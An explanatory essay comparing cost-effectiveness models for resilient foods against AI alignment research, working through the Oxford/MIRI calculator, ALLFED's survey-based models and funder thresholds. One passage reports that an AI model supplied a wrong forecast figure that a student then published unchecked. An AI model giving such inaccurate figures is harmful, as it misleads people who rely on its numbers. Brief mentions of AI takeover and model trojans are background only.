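# Cost-effectiveness models comparing resilience spending with AI alignment research

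## What the models compare and how they count

Cost-effectiveness models of existential risk estimate how far a given sum of money lowers the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its future. Researchers have built them for asteroids, pandemics, nuclear winter and artificial intelligence. Some bear directly on whether a donor with $100 million should fund research on resilient foods, which people could produce after smoke or ash had darkened the sky, or alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) estimates that this sum would cover roughly the whole programme of food research and planning, or support about seventeen alignment researchers for their entire careers, at an average of $6 million each.

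Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. An AI system that permanently took control of the world would cause such a loss even if people survived. A global catastrophe kills or harms people worldwide, but humanity may recover from it. The 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people, according to a count cited in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), but civilization survived. A full-scale nuclear war is harder to classify because its smoke could block the sun for five to ten years, and nobody knows whether the survivors would rebuild.

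Alignment research is meant to stop a catastrophe from starting. Older papers call it "AGI safety", after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every human task at least as well as people can. An early example, from the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, is Dan Weld's work on explainable machine learning. Resilience spending helps society withstand or recover from a catastrophe. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a $5 million radio network for a world whose power grids have failed. It would have ten shortwave stations that can transmit across oceans, and 4,000 receivers that would put 80% of the world's people within a day's journey of printed instructions. The network would not prevent a solar storm or a war, so all its value comes from helping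 people afterwards.

The method was applied to other risks before AI. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, applied it to asteroids. In 2017, Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied it to biological weapons and pandemics, and the Oxford Prioritisation Project built a model of donations to AI safety. Researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a resilient-foods non-profit, and their co-authors then adapted the Oxford model and compared it with their own estimates, first for lost electricity and industry (2021) and then for resilient foods (2022). The alignment half of both ALLFED papers therefore comes from the Oxford model, and the resilience half comes largely from people who work on resilience, although two of the four authors had also published on AGI safety. In November 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a model that covers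 global health, animal welfare and existential risk together, and in May 2026 it launched a fund that uses a newer model to help divide donors' money among causes.

### The shared equation

Behind their different notations, the models multiply the same few quantities:

risk removed per dollar = P × L × T ÷ C

P is the probability of the catastrophe during the period in which the spending gives protection. L is the share of far-future potential lost if the catastrophe happens. Far-future potential is the total value humanity could achieve, set to 100%. For a global catastrophe, L is the conversion factor. T is tractability, the share of that loss which the spending prevents, and C is the cost in dollars. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write the equation as C/(N × L × R), and Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, writes it as Cost/(P × D × A). Both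 invert the same fraction, giving a result in dollars per life or life-year. They count the damage in lives or life-years, whereas the ALLFED papers use a percentage.

In the 2022 comparison the terms have this content:

| Term | Resilient foods | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| P | Yearly chance of nuclear war or a large crop failure, over the years the preparation stays useful | Chance of an AI catastrophe, mostly reckoned over the next 100 years |
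| L | A conversion factor well below 100% | Close to 100%, since the catastrophe is by definition permanent |
| T | Share of the loss that planning and research would prevent | Share of bad outcomes that one more researcher would avert |
| C | Cost of the programme | Cost of that researcher's career |

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the equation. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a sun-blocking war while the food research remains useful, that such a war would destroy 20% of far-future potential, and that $100 million of research would prevent 5% of that loss. The research would then preserve an expected 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001 of far-future potential, or 10⁻¹¹ per dollar. For alignment, suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that destroys all far-future potential, and that $100 million would prevent 0.1% of that loss. That spending would preserve an expected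 0.10 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or 10⁻¹² per dollar.

Resilient foods are ten times as cost-effective as alignment research here, even though the expected loss from AI (10% of the future) is five times the expected loss from war (2%). This is because the assumed tractability of alignment is fifty times lower. If $100 million averted 1% of the AI risk instead of 0.1%, the two options would tie, and no experiment can yet distinguish between those two figures. Errors also multiply, so three inputs that are each three times too high make the result 27 times too high.

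Figures such as 10⁻¹² per dollar are easier to read as basis points per billion dollars. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. At 10⁻¹² per dollar, spending a billion dollars removes 10⁻³ of the risk to the future, which is 0.1%, or 10 basis points. The invented alignment grant therefore scores 10 basis points per billion and the food grant 100. These rates do not predict what a full billion would achieve. The whole expected loss from war in the example is 200 basis points, and a food programme would not remove half of it just because someone spent ten times as much.

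Linch Zhang's forum post *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021) gives some sense of what counts as a good rate. In it, Zhang asked effective altruists (people who try to direct charity by evidence and calculation) how much they would pay to remove one basis point. Zhang favoured funding work that could reliably do this for about $100 million (10 basis points per billion dollars) and leaned weakly against funding it at $1 billion (1 per billion). Zhang later described these figures as off-the-cuff and thought the true price was more likely to be higher than lower.

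Zhang also defined existential risk by a threshold, under which the future must lose more than half of the value it could otherwise have had. In the ALLFED papers, which have no threshold, a 10% chance of losing a fifth of the future counts the same as a 2% chance of losing all of it. Under Zhang's definition, losing a fifth would not count at all. The results can be converted exactly into basis points, but the points mean the same thing only if partial losses count in proportion to their size.

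### When the size of the future matters

None of the calculations so far needed a figure for the value of the future. The good done by a dollar is that value multiplied by the risk the dollar removes, so the value cancels when a donor divides the figure for resilient foods by the figure for alignment. Denkenberger and colleagues rely on this. They assume an upper limit to what humanity can achieve, use the same limit in both halves of the model, and express every loss as a percentage of it.

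The cancellation is not quite exact. If food research saves humanity from nuclear winter, humanity still has to survive AI, so the research saves V discounted by the remaining AI risk. This correction is trivial beside the other uncertainties if that risk is 10%, but it cuts the value of resilient foods by a factor of ten for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is 90% likely.

A comparison with global health requires V again, because a malaria charity's results are measured in lives saved, not percentages of the future, so someone has to assume how many lives the future holds. Matheny assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on for 1.6 million years, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years, and found that a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids would save life-years at about $2.50 each. (Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite the system's cost as $1 billion, which would make it 12.5 cents.)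 At $2.50 each, $20 billion buys 8 billion expected life-years, one two-millionth of the total. Matheny's system therefore removes about 0.00025 basis points of risk per billion dollars, some 40,000 times less than the rate Zhang was ready to pay for, and its cost per life-year is low only because the assumed future is so long.

Newberry's update of the asteroid estimate shows the effect of changing only V. The programme to find large asteroids had cost about $600 million. An asteroid ten kilometres or more across has about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of hitting the Earth in a century. Newberry assumes a 1% chance that such an impact would end humanity and a 5% chance that early detection would avert the damage. If V is 10¹⁴ future lives on Earth, the programme saves a life for about $18,000, which is worse than the roughly $3,500 that Newberry gives for the best traditional charities. If V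 is 10²⁷ lives spread across the solar system, one dollar saves around 500 million lives.

Critics have focused on V. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use standard population models to dispute the claim that preventing extinction must take priority if future people count equally. David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that many writers have overestimated the value of reducing existential risk, often by many orders of magnitude, in part because they neglect the other dangers a surviving humanity would face. If these critics are right, the case for funding either grant over malaria nets is weaker, but the ranking of the two grants barely changes because a smaller V reduces the value of both in nearly the same proportion.

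### The average dollar and the next one

The invented food grant removed 10 basis points for $100 million, an average of 100 per billion, but some of its dollars may achieve more than others. The first $10 million might fund advice to governments on which foods to turn to and remove 4 basis points, a rate of 400 per billion. The last $10 million might fund refinements to a pilot plant and remove 0.2 basis points, a rate of 20 per billion. Marginal cost-effectiveness is the benefit of the next dollar, and it depends on how much others have already spent.

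Whether a donor needs the average or the marginal cost-effectiveness depends on the size of the gift relative to the size of the field. Denkenberger and colleagues put all direct spending on resilient foods up to 2022 at under $1 million, so a gift of $100 million would cover nearly the whole curve of diminishing returns, and the donor needs the average over that amount. They assess alignment research at the point where the field has already spent $3 billion. Another $100 million would change marginal cost-effectiveness very little at that point, so the value of the next dollar can be used for the whole gift. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the 2026 model accounts for diminishing returns by allocating money in steps of $2 million and lowering a fund's marginal cost-effectiveness after each step, so the best recipient can change along the way.

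### Ranges in place of single numbers

Newberry used a single figure for each input. The Oxford Prioritisation Project, the ALLFED papers and Rethink Priorities use ranges because the inputs are so uncertain. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value from each input's range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results. 5% of the results fall below the 5th percentile and 5% exceed the 95th, so 90% lie between them. For alignment research, the 2022 paper has a range of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹¹ per dollar, or 0.2 to 100 basis points per billion dollars.

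Such models also produce a "confidence" that one option beats another, which is the share of draws in which it does. A confidence of 90% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. It accounts for uncertainty about each input, but not for the possibility that the equation leaves something out.

The range of the answer is narrower than multiplying all the pessimistic ends together would suggest, because the chance that three independent inputs all fall below their 5th percentiles in the same draw is 1 in 8,000. But the inputs may not be independent. An early arrival of powerful AI could both raise the probability of an AI catastrophe and shorten the period in which food research is useful, and a model that draws the two separately leaves out this connection. Rethink Priorities named this as a weakness of the 2023 model and warned that unmodeled correlations could reverse its rankings.

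The number of draws a model needs depends on what it simulates. Denkenberger and colleagues used 32,000 draws, with a sampling method that divides each input's distribution into slices of equal probability and shuffles their middle values. Two separate software packages gave matching results. Their model multiplies by the probability of a catastrophe. In the 2023 model from Rethink Priorities, each draw instead randomly determines whether the catastrophe happens and whether the project succeeds, fails or backfires, and the model then counts the people who live as a result. When the model allowed for a long future, its average over 150,000 draws still changed between positive and negative from one run to the next, and became stable only after billions of draws.

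## Estimating what a dollar of alignment research buys

The alignment half of the resilient-foods comparison began as an online calculator for people deciding whether to work on AI safety. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, released it in 2015. *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, the post introducing it, explained that it is very hard to guess directly how likely one more researcher is to avert an existential catastrophe, so the calculator split the question into parts for which people might have better intuitions. Cotton-Barratt and Dewey expected the answer to be right "within a few orders of magnitude".

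The Oxford Prioritisation Project built its 2017 donation model on this calculator. The project was a volunteer group that spent five months deciding where to give £10,000, and one candidate was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does alignment research. *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, by the project's director and secretary, Sittler and Jacob L, describes the group's models as a moderately useful contribution but "extremely speculative". The group built them in its last few weeks, and four of its nine members had dropped out by the end. The money went to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity. Denkenberger and colleagues used a revised version of the MIRI model because they knew of no other credible public model of what AI safety work does for the far future.

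### The calculation step by step

The model starts with the chance of an AI catastrophe that remains after all the safety work people are expected to do anyway, and estimates it in two ways. The first multiplies a 16% chance of any existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, which matches the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, by the share of that risk that comes from AI. The paper gives the average share as 26%, but that is the median of its distribution. The mean is two in seven, or about 29%, which makes the product about 4.6%. The second is a direct estimate of 8%. The model gives the first estimate twice the weight of the second, on the grounds that splitting the question forces more thought, and the weighted average is 5.7%.

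Next comes the effect of one more researcher. The model assumes that about 500 people will be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling all their work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. Shared among 500 extra researchers, that is 0.006% each. The first of them achieves more than the last, and if returns are logarithmic (each doubling of work achieves as much as the one before) the first is worth 1/ln 2, or 1.44, times the average. A newcomer may also draw others into the field, so the model counts each researcher added today as 2.3 eventual researchers. Finally it divides by $6 million, the cost of a career:

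0.057 × (0.03 ÷ 500) × 1.44 × 2.3 ÷ $6,000,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹² per dollar

This equals 19 basis points per billion dollars. One career removes about 0.0011% of existential risk, or 1 part in 88,000. Cotton-Barratt and Dewey suggested comparing this figure with 1 in 10 billion, since fewer than 10 billion people now share whatever influence humanity has over its future. A career that did much worse would waste a person's share of that influence. The model's researcher exceeds this benchmark by a factor of more than 100,000.

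However, the inputs are ranges, and their low and high ends give very different answers. The table shows the results of setting one input at a time to Denkenberger and colleagues' 5th or 95th percentile while keeping the others at their averages.

| Input | Less favourable value | Basis points per billion | More favourable value | Basis points per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe (direct estimate) | 0.8% | 3 | 20% | 66 |
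| Bad outcomes averted by doubling all work | 0.1% | 0.6 | 10% | 63 |
| Eventual number of researchers | 1,000 | 9 | 90 | 105 |
| Researchers gained for each one added | 0.75 | 6 | 5 | 41 |
| Cost of a career | $10 million | 11 | $3 million | 38 |

The model multiplies its inputs, so someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 23% instead of 5.7% gets an answer four times as large, 76 basis points. Tractability has the widest range, a factor of 100, while the cost of a career varies only about threefold.

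The estimate depends on the shape of each input's distribution as well as its limits. In an earlier version of the comparison, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* (2018), Denkenberger replaced some of the Oxford model's distributions because they allowed negative probabilities of catastrophe. That change alone doubled the estimated value of AI work. The 2022 paper still uses a normal distribution for the number of researchers. With the paper's limits, about 2% of draws would fall below zero unless the software cut them off. Draws just above zero would also distort the estimate, because the model divides by the number of researchers, and a tiny field makes each new researcher look enormously valuable.

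### What supports the 3%

The paper takes the tractability question from Cotton-Barratt and Dewey and answers it with a range of 0.1% to 10%, which isn't based on any experiment or historical record. The range is lognormal, so its median is 1%, but a minority of high draws raises the average to 3%. Using the median instead of the average lowers the result from 19 basis points to about 6.

Some of the calculator's first readers doubted that anyone could answer the question. One wrote that the tool had only replaced one confusing probability with two others. The reply was that people find it much easier to judge a reasonable range for the parts than for the whole. That may be true, but those ranges are still based on intuition.

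Doubling the research effort makes the difference only if the work required to solve alignment lies between what the field would otherwise do and twice that amount. If alignment is easier, the existing researchers will solve it without help, and if it is harder, twice as many will also fail. Suppose somebody has no idea how much work is required and spreads the probability evenly over thirty doublings, a factor of a billion. Each doubling then has about a 3% chance of being decisive. With ten doublings, a factor of a thousand, the chance is 10%. The model's 3% can therefore be read as expressing something close to total ignorance about the difficulty of the problem, and anyone who claims to know more should probably use a higher or a much lower number.

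A commenter on the forum post *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* reasoned similarly. The post assumed a 10% chance that the alignment community would avert a disaster and divided that by the number of people in the field. The commenter objected that this gives the average contribution and overstates the next person's, since 500 people surely have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have. The commenter proposed spreading the chance over doublings of effort, and thought another doubling might cut the risk by 5% to 10%. In the Oxford model, that would give 32 to 63 basis points per billion.

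The same commenter linked tractability to the chance of catastrophe. If disaster is nearly certain without alignment work, the work has more risk to remove, so any given doubling is more likely to remove some of it. But someone might also raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe after concluding that the problem is harder than it looked, and they should then lower their tractability estimate too. Multiplying the answer by four because the risk is four times higher is right only if the higher risk estimate doesn't reflect a change in how hard the problem seems.

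Another reader of the post doubted that any smooth curve describes such research. A brilliant individual may have almost no chance of solving alignment alone while a whole organisation has a real one, so returns may rise before they fall. Readers of the original calculator said that timing matters too, because early researchers choose the field's direction and some work has to happen in sequence however many people are available. The calculator's makers agreed that it left this out, but guessed that the omission changed the answer by less than a factor of ten.

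### The chance of an AI catastrophe

Forecasters disagree about this input by roughly as much as the model's range allows. In 2022 the organisation that became the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with more than 200 participants. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts* reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record on earlier questions, put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while specialists put it at 3%. In the Oxford model these figures give 1.3 and 10 basis points per billion dollars.

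Both extinction forecasts are probably too low for this purpose, because the tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which leaves out a permanent AI takeover that most people survive. The forecasts for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years were 2.13% and 12%, but that question is too broad because it includes disasters from which people might recover.

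Alignment research could prevent only some AI catastrophes, because an AI system that faithfully helps its user build a weapon is aligned with that user. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the total chance of an unrecoverable AI catastrophe at 11.7%. Of this, 5.7 percentage points come from loss of control over AI systems and 6.0 from other routes, such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely or worse. A modeller therefore has to either enter 11.7% and halve the tractability figure, or enter only the 5.7% from loss of control, which happens to equal the average in the Oxford model.

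The most recent attempt to value an alignment career is *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), which a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania wrote using calculations made with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. It starts from the most sceptical credible forecasters the student could find and tries to keep every other assumption modest. It concludes that one more safety researcher does as much good as donating $5 million a year to the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. A reader then found that the post misreported the estimate of one forecasting group, Samotsvety. The student had probably not checked a number that Claude supplied. The same reader judged that the rest of the calculation held up and that the group's real estimate strengthened the case for safety work.

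The Oxford model gives a similar figure if only people alive today count. Removing 0.0011% of the risk that 9 billion people die saves about 100,000 expected lives per career. At $3,500 a life, a charity would need $350 million to match that, or about $9 million a year over forty years. The agreement is weak evidence, because the student's calculation also uses an assumed value for tractability.

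### The size and cost of the field

The Oxford Prioritisation Project put the cost of a MIRI researcher's whole career at $1.8 million, according to a reply in the forum thread *Quant model for AI safety donations*. Denkenberger and colleagues raised this to $6 million. With the older figure and the other inputs unchanged, their result would be 63 basis points per billion dollars instead of 19.

Even $6 million may be too low for a research career. When the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, modelled its own programmes in 2023, it budgeted $500,000 a year for a talented research scientist. At that rate a thirty-year career costs $15 million, which lowers the result to about 8 basis points. The Oxford model also has no separate term for computing power, and researchers who train or test large AI models need a lot of it. If computing power doubled the cost of a career, it would halve the benefit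 per dollar.

The model assigns no cost to the 2.3 researchers gained for each one added. Denkenberger and colleagues concede that somebody would have to pay them, and that leaving out this cost makes alignment research look more cost-effective. If the same donors pay for all the researchers, the extra cost cancels out the spillover benefit and the result is again about 8 basis points.

The number of eventual researchers is a forecast of the field's size at an unknown date. One commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected that 100 was already too low a minimum, given the staff of Anthropic, Redwood Research, MIRI and several university centres. If the field reaches 5,000 people and doubling its work still averts 3% of the bad outcomes, each newcomer averts a tenth as much and the result is about 2 basis points per billion dollars. Headcount will also become a poor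 measure of effort as AI systems take over parts of the research.

Impact also varies greatly between researchers. The same commenter expected most of it to come from a handful of people, and thought applicants could partly guess whether they would be among them. A donor should expect more than the model's average if they can identify such people, and less if they fund whoever is available.

### Counting research instead of risk

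The Center for AI Safety models avoid the tractability question by measuring only the research produced, in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work by a research scientist of standard ability on adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). The models give extra weight to more able researchers and more relevant topics, and count only research that would not have happened without the programme.

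After weighting, one year of a talented scientist's work on trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) counts as 84 quality-adjusted years of research, or 170 per million dollars. Supporting a PhD student on the same subject for five years costs $250,000 and yields 35 quality-adjusted years per million dollars.

Programmes that recruit or redirect researchers vary far more than this in cost-effectiveness. Atlas, a $9 million programme for students, yields 4.7 quality-adjusted years per million dollars, and a university student group yields 140. A safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, yields 3,300. A social event at the same conference, which cost $5,200, comes out at 29,000, over 6,000 times the figure for Atlas.

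As an illustration, the Oxford model can be used to convert those figures into reductions in AI risk. If paying the scientist directly removes 19 basis points of risk per billion dollars, Atlas removes about 0.5 and the social event about 3,200. At that rate, a billion dollars of conference parties would remove more than five times the total AI risk in the model, so the social event figure can apply only to a single cheap event. The range also suggests that "a dollar of alignment research" covers very different purchases.

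The Center for AI Safety did not convert its results into basis points because, it says, that would require strong assumptions about how research leads to better outcomes. Its own unit is easier to check, since a programme can count its participants and see which subjects they go on to study. But the work of politicians and lobbyists has no value in this unit, and the unit cannot be used to compare alignment research with resilient foods.

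Even among research programmes, the results depend on a judgement about how the value of research changes over time. The models treat research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed, so a year of work today is worth six years of work eight years from now. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, because better AI systems will be available to study, a year of work today is worth only about a quarter of a year of work eight years from now. The choice between these assumptions can change whether programmes for students or programmes for working researchers rank higher.

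### What funders are willing to pay

Grantmakers who must decide without a model often use a price for reducing existential risk, such as Zhang's $100 million to $1 billion per basis point (0.01%) in *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off*. Such prices aren't evidence that anyone can reduce risk for that amount. Zhang meant them partly as a way to screen out whole subjects. Asteroids, for example, pose an existential risk of about one in a million this century, so they can't justify spending more than 1% of the price of a basis point.

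The Oxford model's estimate of 19 basis points per billion dollars would meet the stricter of Zhang's two thresholds, which is 10 basis points per billion dollars. If tractability were 0.1%, alignment research would meet neither threshold.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, has used a much lower bar. Its figure for the last dollar, meaning the least valuable grant it expects to make before its money runs out, is $200 trillion per world saved. This rate equals $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction, or 0.05 basis points per billion dollars. The Oxford estimate is nearly 400 times as cost-effective, and even the bottom of Denkenberger and colleagues' range, 0.2 basis points per billion, is four times as good. These figures are compatible because a funder with a large budget should expect its best grants to do far more than its last one.

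Ordinary government cost-benefit analysis sets about the same bar. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts* values an American life at $7 million, discounts the future at 3% a year and ignores future generations. If AI extinction risk by 2100 is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated, removing one hundredth of that risk would be worth up to $10.5 billion to the United States government, or about $28 billion per basis point.

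In the Oxford model, fifty extra researchers would remove 1% of the AI risk at a cost of $300 million. The benefit to the United States alone would be about 35 times the cost, even using the superforecasters' low estimate of that risk. If tractability were at the bottom of its range, the same reduction would cost about $9 billion and barely break even.

It is unclear how much such calculations influence real grants. A commenter on the same post said they had never seen a rough calculation that justified an existential-risk grant, although Open Philanthropy had published samples for grants in other fields.

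### Research that adds to the danger

All the estimates so far assume that alignment research helps or, at worst, does nothing. Denkenberger and colleagues set aside the possibility of harm because they consider it unlikely overall and see no obvious reason why it would affect alignment research more than resilient foods. Their model nonetheless deducts a small amount from the value of resilient foods, in case a backup food supply encourages countries to keep larger nuclear arsenals, but deducts nothing from the value of alignment research.

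A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* listed several ways that safety work could do harm particular to AI. Safety researchers have reasons to speak well of their field and their employers, and may give governments false confidence. Researchers who want recognition may publish ideas that help others build more powerful systems. Fixing small failures may remove the warnings that would have prepared society for a large one. The commenter also quoted Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, who passed on the scientist Michael Nielsen's suggestion that worry about AI risk had helped create DeepMind and OpenAI and so sped up AI development overall. Berger did not vouch for the claim, but thought that people concerned about AI had given it too little attention.

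None of the models discussed here includes the chance that a project does harm, though this is easy to add. If a project has a 25% chance of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, its expected value halves, from 19 basis points per billion dollars to 9.5. At a 50% chance, its expected value is zero. If harmful projects do four times as much damage as helpful ones do good, a 20% chance of harm is enough to reduce the expected value to zero.

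Whether faster AI progress counts as harm is uncertain. A GiveWell blog post built a simple model using a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. In that model, speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks. According to the post, however, the result was highly sensitive to some inputs that are very hard to estimate, and other values would reverse it.

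## Estimating what a dollar of resilient food and backup industry buys

The smoke from a full-scale nuclear war could ruin most of the world's harvests for years. A supervolcano or a large asteroid could do the same, though Denkenberger and colleagues think both are less likely. The world keeps about half a year's supply of food. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that if the sun stayed blocked for five years, roughly 90% of the people who survived the attacks would starve, even with continued international trade.

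Storing enough food for such a period would cost tens of trillions of dollars, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, the 2018 version of the comparison. Resilient foods would cost far less to prepare because people would produce most of them only after the catastrophe. They include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar from plant fibre, crops from simple tropical greenhouses, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Most of the world's industry would still work after the war, and some companies already make bacterial protein for fish feed. The spending in the model pays for research, pilot plants and government plans, so that countries could switch to these foods before their stores ran out.

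### Preparing for nuclear war

The 2022 paper has two versions of the food model. The S model takes some of its inputs from a survey of researchers and the rest from Denkenberger, while the E model uses the judgement of Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors. These are the average values for nuclear war:

| Input | S model | E model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war, per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
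| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Far-future potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 20% |
| Benefit lost to moral hazard | 4% | 0.4% |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

For the E model, the calculation is:

0.005 × 75 × 0.07 × 0.20 × 0.996 ÷ $40,000,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar

For the S model, the survey asked what about $100 million would achieve, so it makes more sense to divide by that sum than by $80 million:

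0.006 × 20 × 0.42 × 0.30 × 0.96 ÷ $100,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar

(Dividing by $80 million gives 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.) In the common unit of basis points per billion dollars, the S model gives about 1,500 and the E model 1,300, compared with 19 for alignment research. These rates apply only to a programme of roughly the stated size.

The two results are close only because large disagreements cancel out. Sandberg thinks a nuclear war would destroy a sixth as much of the future as the survey respondents do, but he expects the preparation to last almost four times as long and to cost less. Using his 7% loss with the other S model inputs gives about 240 basis points per billion dollars, while combining the 42% loss with his 75-year duration gives 5,400.

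The S model bases its chance of war on a study of how the United States or Russia might launch an attack in the mistaken belief that the other had already done so. In 2018 Denkenberger used that study's range unchanged, which ran up to 7% a year. A reader objected that 7% would mean a war every 14 years, which is hard to square with more than seventy years without one. The 2022 paper corrects for the absence of such a war since 1975, which lowers the average from about 2% a year to 0.76%, and reduces it further for each future year of peace. Sandberg estimated about 1.4% a year from the years without nuclear war since 1945, then halved it by judgement. Neither version includes a war involving China, and the S model also leaves out deliberate attacks, so both may underestimate the chance of war.

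The $80 million cost comes from a 2016 paper by two of the authors. An international agricultural research centre spends $20 million to $50 million a year, and a pilot plant for a new chemical process costs about $10 million on average. So $80 million would pay for a few pilot plants and a year or two of a research centre's work.

Moral hazard is the risk that a backup food supply makes nuclear war more likely or more destructive. Mikhail Gorbachev said that predictions of nuclear winter were one reason for cutting the Soviet arsenal. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that these predictions raised the expected death toll about tenfold, and that cuts made before the Cold War ended reduced the possible damage by about 10%. If a change of roughly 1,000% in the perceived harm changed the actual harm by 10%, they reason, food preparation would lose about 1% of its benefit. The S model uses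 4% to be cautious, and the E model uses 0.4% because the Soviet Union was also running out of money. One historical episode is weak evidence, but the estimate does not need to be precise, because if preparation prevents 30% of the loss, nuclear war would have to become 43% more likely before preparation did more harm than good to the far future.

### Smaller food shortfalls

The same preparation would help if world food production suddenly fell by about 10%, for example after a regional nuclear war, a new crop disease or an eruption like the one that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816. In the S model, such a shortfall has a 3% chance of happening each year and would reduce far-future potential by 13%. In the E model, the chance is 0.9% a year and the loss is 0.03%. Both models assume that preparation would prevent 30% of the loss.

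This adds about 2,300 basis points per billion dollars to the S model, more than nuclear war contributes, but only 15 to the E model. The totals become about 3,700 for the S model and 1,300 for the E model.

The 13% figure is hard to believe. At 3% a year, the world should expect three such shortfalls a century, and if each destroyed 13% of the remaining potential, they would destroy about a third of humanity's future. Yet the alignment half of the same paper puts existential risk from all causes over the next century at 16%. The possibility that a food crisis could lead to nuclear war is weak support for the figure, because the S model already counts nuclear war separately. Without the smaller shortfalls, the model's total falls by more than half.

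### The published comparison with alignment research

The journal version gives the following ratios of average cost-effectiveness, together with the "confidence" that food is the better option.

| Money spent on resilient foods | S model: ratio | S model: confidence | E model: ratio | E model: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |
| Average over the programme | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
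| Next dollar in 2022 | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |

The ratios for the next dollar are so high because Denkenberger and colleagues assume logarithmic returns, and the field had spent very little by then. ALLFED has continued its work since, so the ratios of 400 and 100 don't apply to a donation made today.

The average inputs imply a larger lead over alignment than the published ratios of 20 and 10, since dividing 3,700 and 1,300 by alignment's 19 gives about 195 and 70. The food half of the comparison does not seem to cause this discrepancy, because multiplying its average inputs gives almost the same results as the published ones. Denkenberger and colleagues report that completing the preparation a year earlier would preserve 0.2% of far-future potential in the S model and 0.008% in the E model.

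The published ratios would make sense if alignment research averaged 130 to 190 basis points per billion in the simulation. That average would be above the 95th percentile of 100, which happens only when a few extreme draws dominate. These may be draws in which the number of alignment researchers falls close to zero. This explanation is a guess, because the paper does not report the average for alignment. If it is right, the published ratios understate resilient food's lead over alignment research, given the paper's own inputs.

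Denkenberger and colleagues also tested how many inputs they had to move to the pessimistic end of their ranges before alignment research became more cost-effective. It took three changes in the S model and five in the E model. In the S model, the chance of nuclear war had to fall to 0.0048% a year, the share of the loss prevented had to fall to 3%, and the harm from smaller shortfalls had to become negligible.

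However, they ran this test only on the next dollar in 2022, where food had a lead of 400 or 100. The lead at the 100 millionth dollar is much easier to reverse. In the E model, setting only the annual chance of nuclear war to its pessimistic value of 0.018% would reverse it. In the S model, two changes would be enough, such as a cost of $190 million and preparation that stays useful for only five years. The test therefore supports spending a first few million dollars on resilient foods much more strongly than spending on the whole programme.

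### Eight replies

ALLFED sent its survey to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes and received eight replies. Four came from people affiliated with ALLFED, including two of the paper's authors. For each draw, the S model picks one of the eight answers at random. The answers on nuclear war ranged from about 1% to 90% of far-future potential, so a single 90% answer contributes 11 of the 42 percentage points in the average.

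Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that ALLFED members probably overestimate both the harm from nuclear war and the benefit of resilient foods. Other respondents could guess the survey's purpose, and the wording may also have influenced them, since asking for the "percent mitigation" from preparation implies that there would be some. The researchers still preferred the survey to using only their own estimates because it included a wider range of opinion.

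The averages have also changed by more than the extra reply can explain. In 2018 Denkenberger reported seven replies, with an average loss of 17% from nuclear war. An eighth reply would have to exceed 200% to raise this average to 42%, so either some respondents changed their answers or Denkenberger calculated the averages differently. The share of the loss prevented also rose, from 17% to 30%. With the 2018 values for both inputs, the nuclear-war part of the S model comes to about 330 basis points per billion instead of 1,500.

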